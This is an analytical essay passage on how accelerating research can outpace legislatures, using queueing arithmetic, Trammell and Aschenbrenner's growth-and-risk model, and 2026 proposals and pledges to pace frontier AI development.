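If 20 hazards were waiting for laws and parliament started on each without delay, it would have to work on 20 laws at once. Suppose instead that it can start only one such law a year, and that each still takes four years. That is twice the capacity it needs at the old pace of one new hazard every two years.

| Research speed-up | New hazards per year | Growth of the queue per year | Gap for a hazard that appears after ten years |
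|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 14 years |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 44 years |

When research runs ten times faster, the queue grows by four hazards a year. After ten years, 40 hazards are waiting for parliament to start on them. A new hazard at that point waits 40 years before parliament starts on it and another four years for a law.

Parliament can keep up with research that is at most twice as fast, and only if hazards appear at regular intervals. If they appear at random, several sometimes arrive close together and have to queue. By a standard formula for such queues, at the old pace of research a hazard waits half a year on average before parliament starts work on it, and when research is 1.8 times as fast it waits 4.5 years. The average gap between hazard and rule therefore rises from 4.5 to 8.5 years.

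*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, describes the choice an overloaded institution faces. It can limit each reviewer's workload, which keeps the review careful but lets the backlog grow, or it can let work through with less review. If demand keeps compounding, extra capacity only postpones the choice. The software company whose pull requests tripled chose to check fewer of them, and a parliament could likewise pass laws its members have hardly read.

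Parliament can reduce the danger by dealing with the most serious hazards first, although this does not shorten the queue. If one hazard in five is serious and parliament can tell which, it can deal with the one serious hazard that appears each year and leave the other four. A single law might also cover five related hazards. Both methods require legislators to recognise what the hazards are before studying each one, which is harder when the hazards are new.

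### Faster research, same total exposure

For a fixed list of hazards, faster research may not change the total danger, even if it leaves twenty hazards without a rule at once instead of two.

Take a list of ten hazards. Each goes four years without a rule, and during each of those years it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Parliament can work on all ten laws at once, so there is no queue. Total exposure is the number of years each hazard spends without a rule, added up over all the hazards:

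total exposure = number of hazards × gap = 10 × 4 = 40 hazard-years

The speed of research does not appear in the formula.

| | Old pace | Research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which the last hazard appears | 20 | 2 |
| Most hazards without a rule at once | 2 | 10 |
| Highest risk of disaster per year | about 2% | about 10% |
| Total exposure in hazard-years | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of at least one disaster | 33% | 33% |

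Acceleration concentrates the same total exposure into a shorter time. People live with a risk of up to 10% a year for a much shorter period, ending in year 6, instead of about 2% a year for most of two decades. Total exposure stays the same only if researchers stop at the end of the list. If they used their extra speed to find more hazards, as in Gustafson's version of a speed-up, total exposure over the two decades would rise about tenfold.

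The result also fails if hazards have to queue for legislation. If parliament can start only one law a year, the fast list adds 36 hazard-years of waiting. This raises total exposure from 40 to 76 hazard-years and the chance of at least one disaster from 33% to 53%.

The calculation treats the hazards as independent, but some may be dangerous mainly in combination. For example, software for designing viruses is more dangerous once laboratories can make DNA cheaply. At the old pace, each hazard overlaps with the next for two years, which adds up to 18 years across all pairs. At the fast pace, every hazard overlaps with every other, and the total is 147 years. If pairs cause the disasters, acceleration makes the list about eight times as dangerous. Research can also keep making a single hazard cheaper to use while parliament works on the rule, which raises the risk in each of the four years.

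This calculation also assumes that legislators learn nothing from one hazard to the next. Suppose instead that passing a first law lets parliament finish later ones in two years rather than four. At the old pace, the first law takes effect in year 6, just as the third hazard appears. Eight of the ten hazards benefit, and total exposure falls from 40 hazard-years to 24. At the fast pace, all ten hazards appear before the first law is ready, so exposure stays at 40. Learning from disasters works the same way, because a society can apply the lessons only to hazards that have yet to appear.

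A further assumption is that society recovers from each disaster before the next. The chance of two or more disasters is about 6% at either pace, but at the fast pace they would all happen within six years, so the second might strike before hospitals and public budgets had recovered from the first. If the harm is permanent, as with human extinction, a single disaster is enough to prevent recovery, and the probability of one is 33% at either pace. Acceleration then brings the expected date of that disaster forward by about ten years, and nobody can learn from it afterwards.

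### What brings the danger to an end?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from the world being in a dangerous condition, and it grows the longer that condition lasts. A step risk comes from making a particular change. A virus that any competent laboratory could build is a state risk, and the experiment that first creates it is a step risk, because the experiment might go wrong. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. If each step is equally dangerous at any speed, slower development adds months of state risk and leaves the total step risk unchanged.

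The ten hazards on the list are state risks, but their total didn't depend on the speed of research because a law ended each one after four years. The effect of acceleration on a state risk depends on what ends it. Faster research shortens the danger if a later technology ends it, such as a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses, but lengthens the danger if it ends when a rule takes effect on a fixed date. For example, if a treaty takes effect in 2035 regardless of the pace of research, a hazard that appears in 2032 lacks a rule for three years. If acceleration brings that hazard forward to 2028, it lacks a rule for seven years.

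### Growing out of danger

The most developed case for faster growth as a route to safety comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They study existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the annual risk depends only on the level of technology. The risk at each level therefore counts for as many years as the world spends there:

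cumulative risk = sum over all levels of (annual risk × years spent at that level)

chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

For example, suppose the world spends 50 years at an annual risk of 0.1%, then 50 years at 0.3%, and is safe after that. Cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82%. If technology moves ten times faster, each dangerous period lasts only five years. Cumulative risk is then 0.02, and the chance of survival is 98%. People living through this would see the annual risk triple after five years instead of 50, and might conclude that the acceleration had made the world less safe.

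If the risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe happens sooner or later however fast technology advances, so acceleration can't make it more likely. Stopping progress doesn't help either, because the annual risk would then stay positive for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a reset to the technology of 1924. The annual risk might be lower than today, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if they repeated the century often enough, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

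This simple model gives no reason to expect technology to become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a reason by letting a government give up some consumption to lower the risk, for instance by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so the government gives up more consumption for safety. The annual risk first rises with technology and then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve that some economists draw for pollution. Expecting a richer future also makes the government more careful now, because a catastrophe would destroy more.

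The annual risk falls fast enough for long-term survival only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly as people get richer. In a simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that uses standard economic values for the rate of this drop and for growth, the annual risk is about 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is 65%, and skipping ten years of development raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. They chose the date of the turning point to make the illustration clear, so it is not a forecast.

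Their result is less clear for step risks, which they call transition risks. If ten experiments are equally dangerous whether laboratories run them together or in sequence, acceleration doesn't change the total risk. If doubling the pace quadruples the annual risk, the total risk doubles. A government that responds well can offset some of this increase, because some safety measures protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses costs the same no matter how many laboratories are operating, although each laboratory still needs its own protective equipment.

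In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, overstates this when it takes the revision as support for the view that "risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." The newsletter itself quotes a passage in which risk can rise again if growth is too fast. The 2024 version also states that the paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since faster growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

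### What if the government responds late?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's stronger results assume that a government adjusts its safety policy immediately and in the way that is best for its citizens. Carl Shulman, discussing a 2019 draft in the thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the later fall in risk. Competing governments might then all want more safety and still fail to provide it.

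According to *Summary*, David Thorstad made a different objection to the 2020 version, that it treated consumption as the cause of the risk when in practice the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 version, the risk depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers his objection. But they concede that the effect of acceleration can shrink or reverse if policy is poor.

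In their example, policy improves on a fixed schedule, whatever technology does. As an illustration, the risk of a catastrophe could start at 1% a year. If the danger from technology grows slowly enough, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is just under 2%. If technology accelerates enough, the annual risk still falls every year, but so slowly that the chance of a catastrophe is about 17% over the first century and approaches certainty after that.

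A parliament that always reacts four years late is a milder case, which their formula also approximately describes. Suppose the annual risk has passed its peak, and policy always suits the technology of four years earlier. At the simulation's growth rate of 2% a year, the delay raises the annual risk by about 10%. At 20%, technology gets further ahead in four years, and the annual risk is 2.6 times what it would be with prompt policy. But the world spends only a tenth as long at each level of technology, so cumulative risk still falls to about a quarter of its value at 2% growth. Beyond this tenfold acceleration, faster growth soon raises cumulative risk again. With an eight-year delay, cumulative risk is lowest at only about a fivefold acceleration.

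This calculation assumes that wealth grows as fast as danger, which uneven acceleration may prevent. Jones and Tonetti's weak links could hold economic growth at around 2.5% a year while research in biology runs ten times faster. New dangers would then appear at the pace of research, while people's willingness to pay for safety would grow only at the pace of the economy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies only when everything that affects risk accelerates, so a world with fast research and slow growth is closer to their example in which policy follows a fixed schedule.

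### More capacity, an earlier start or slower research

The table compares several ways to close the gap in the earlier example, where the parliament can pass one law a year while research creates five hazards a year.

| Remedy | Hazards without a rule at any time | Growth of the queue per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | keeps rising | 4 |
| Five laws a year | 20 | 0 |
| Five laws a year, each started with the research | 17 | 0 |
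| Five laws a year, each taking two years instead of four | 10 | 0 |
| Research twice as fast as at first instead of ten times | 4 | 0 |
| The same, with each law started with the research | 1 | 0 |

More capacity prevents a queue but still leaves 20 hazards without a rule, because each law takes four years. The extra capacity is probably affordable, as Baumol argued of stagnant services in general. If committee staff's pay rises with everyone else's, five times as many staff would cost about five times the share of national income, such as 0.1% instead of 0.02%. But money can't buy more attention from party leaders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some public institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research.

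Starting earlier helps a parliament less when research is faster. As with a single hazard, a parliament that starts on the same day as the researchers gains three years if research runs at twice the old speed, but only seven months if it runs at ten times the old speed. Slower research therefore makes other remedies work better, and it also reduces the number of new hazards per year.

Slowing research also delays vaccines and other benefits, and it prolongs any danger that only a later technology can end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that governments may reduce the risk of pandemics more by supporting vaccines and discouraging pathogen engineering than by changing the speed of all research. Nielsen thinks some discoveries might allow no defence. If a cheap and easy recipe for mass destruction had no countermeasure, the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to it,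 and neither faster lawmaking nor faster growth would help.

A short pause in research does little for an overloaded parliament. During a year without new hazards, the queue would shrink by one instead of growing by four, and it would return to its former length within three months of research resuming. For the fixed list of ten hazards, slowing research to twice its old speed is enough to prevent a queue, which brings exposure from 76 hazard-years back to 40.

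### Proposals to pace AI development

AI developers have asked for ways to slow down. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opened his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down later, since competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

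In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. As Gan reports, Amodei argues that slower progress could buy a year or two for safety research and testing. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed more specific measures, which Gan describes:

- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models
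- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%
- a lag of, say, nine months before companies may use new models for AI research
- a limit on the risk each company may create, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month

Gan models a company whose regulator promises both a limit on the monthly risk of losing control of AI and a delay of no more than 12 months. At full speed, development would take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 75%. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. Without further safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit. If the company put all its computing power into that research, it would need just over 17 months to reduce the risk to the limit. With the delay, it has at most 30 months, so both promises can hold only if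 safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

A company can keep both promises by first putting all its computing power into safety research and then following the original development schedule. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers to follow that schedule, instead of the half it would have needed originally. It can use the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

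Nobody has measured how much a month of such research improves safety. If it improves safety only a little, the two promises conflict, and a pause may mostly prolong the danger from models already in use. At a 1% monthly risk, a year's pause carries an 11% chance of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if the safety work lowers later risk by more than that. A pause also helps legislation less than it helps technical research, because twelve months cover most of the 17 months of safety work in Gan's example but only a quarter of the time needed for a law that takes four years.

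Competition limits how long a pause can last. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead of the next one, which would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A regulator would also have to check how companies divide their computing power, which is hard because a company could label ordinary research as safety work. The AI Futures Project's risk limit would be even harder to enforce because it requires an outside assessment of the risk itself.

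In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a more general case for limiting speed. In their model, people learn about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting, and nobody can undo its spread. A regulator that doesn't know what the company knows gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the technology may expand and revising the cap as evidence comes in. They add that slower expansion gives governments time to put legal rules in place. But the regulator in the model can revise and enforce the cap immediately. If every revision needed a new law, the cap would always be based on evidence four years old, so a legislature would have to let an agency adjust it.

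By early October 2026, support for pacing had produced mostly voluntary commitments. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported in September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors.
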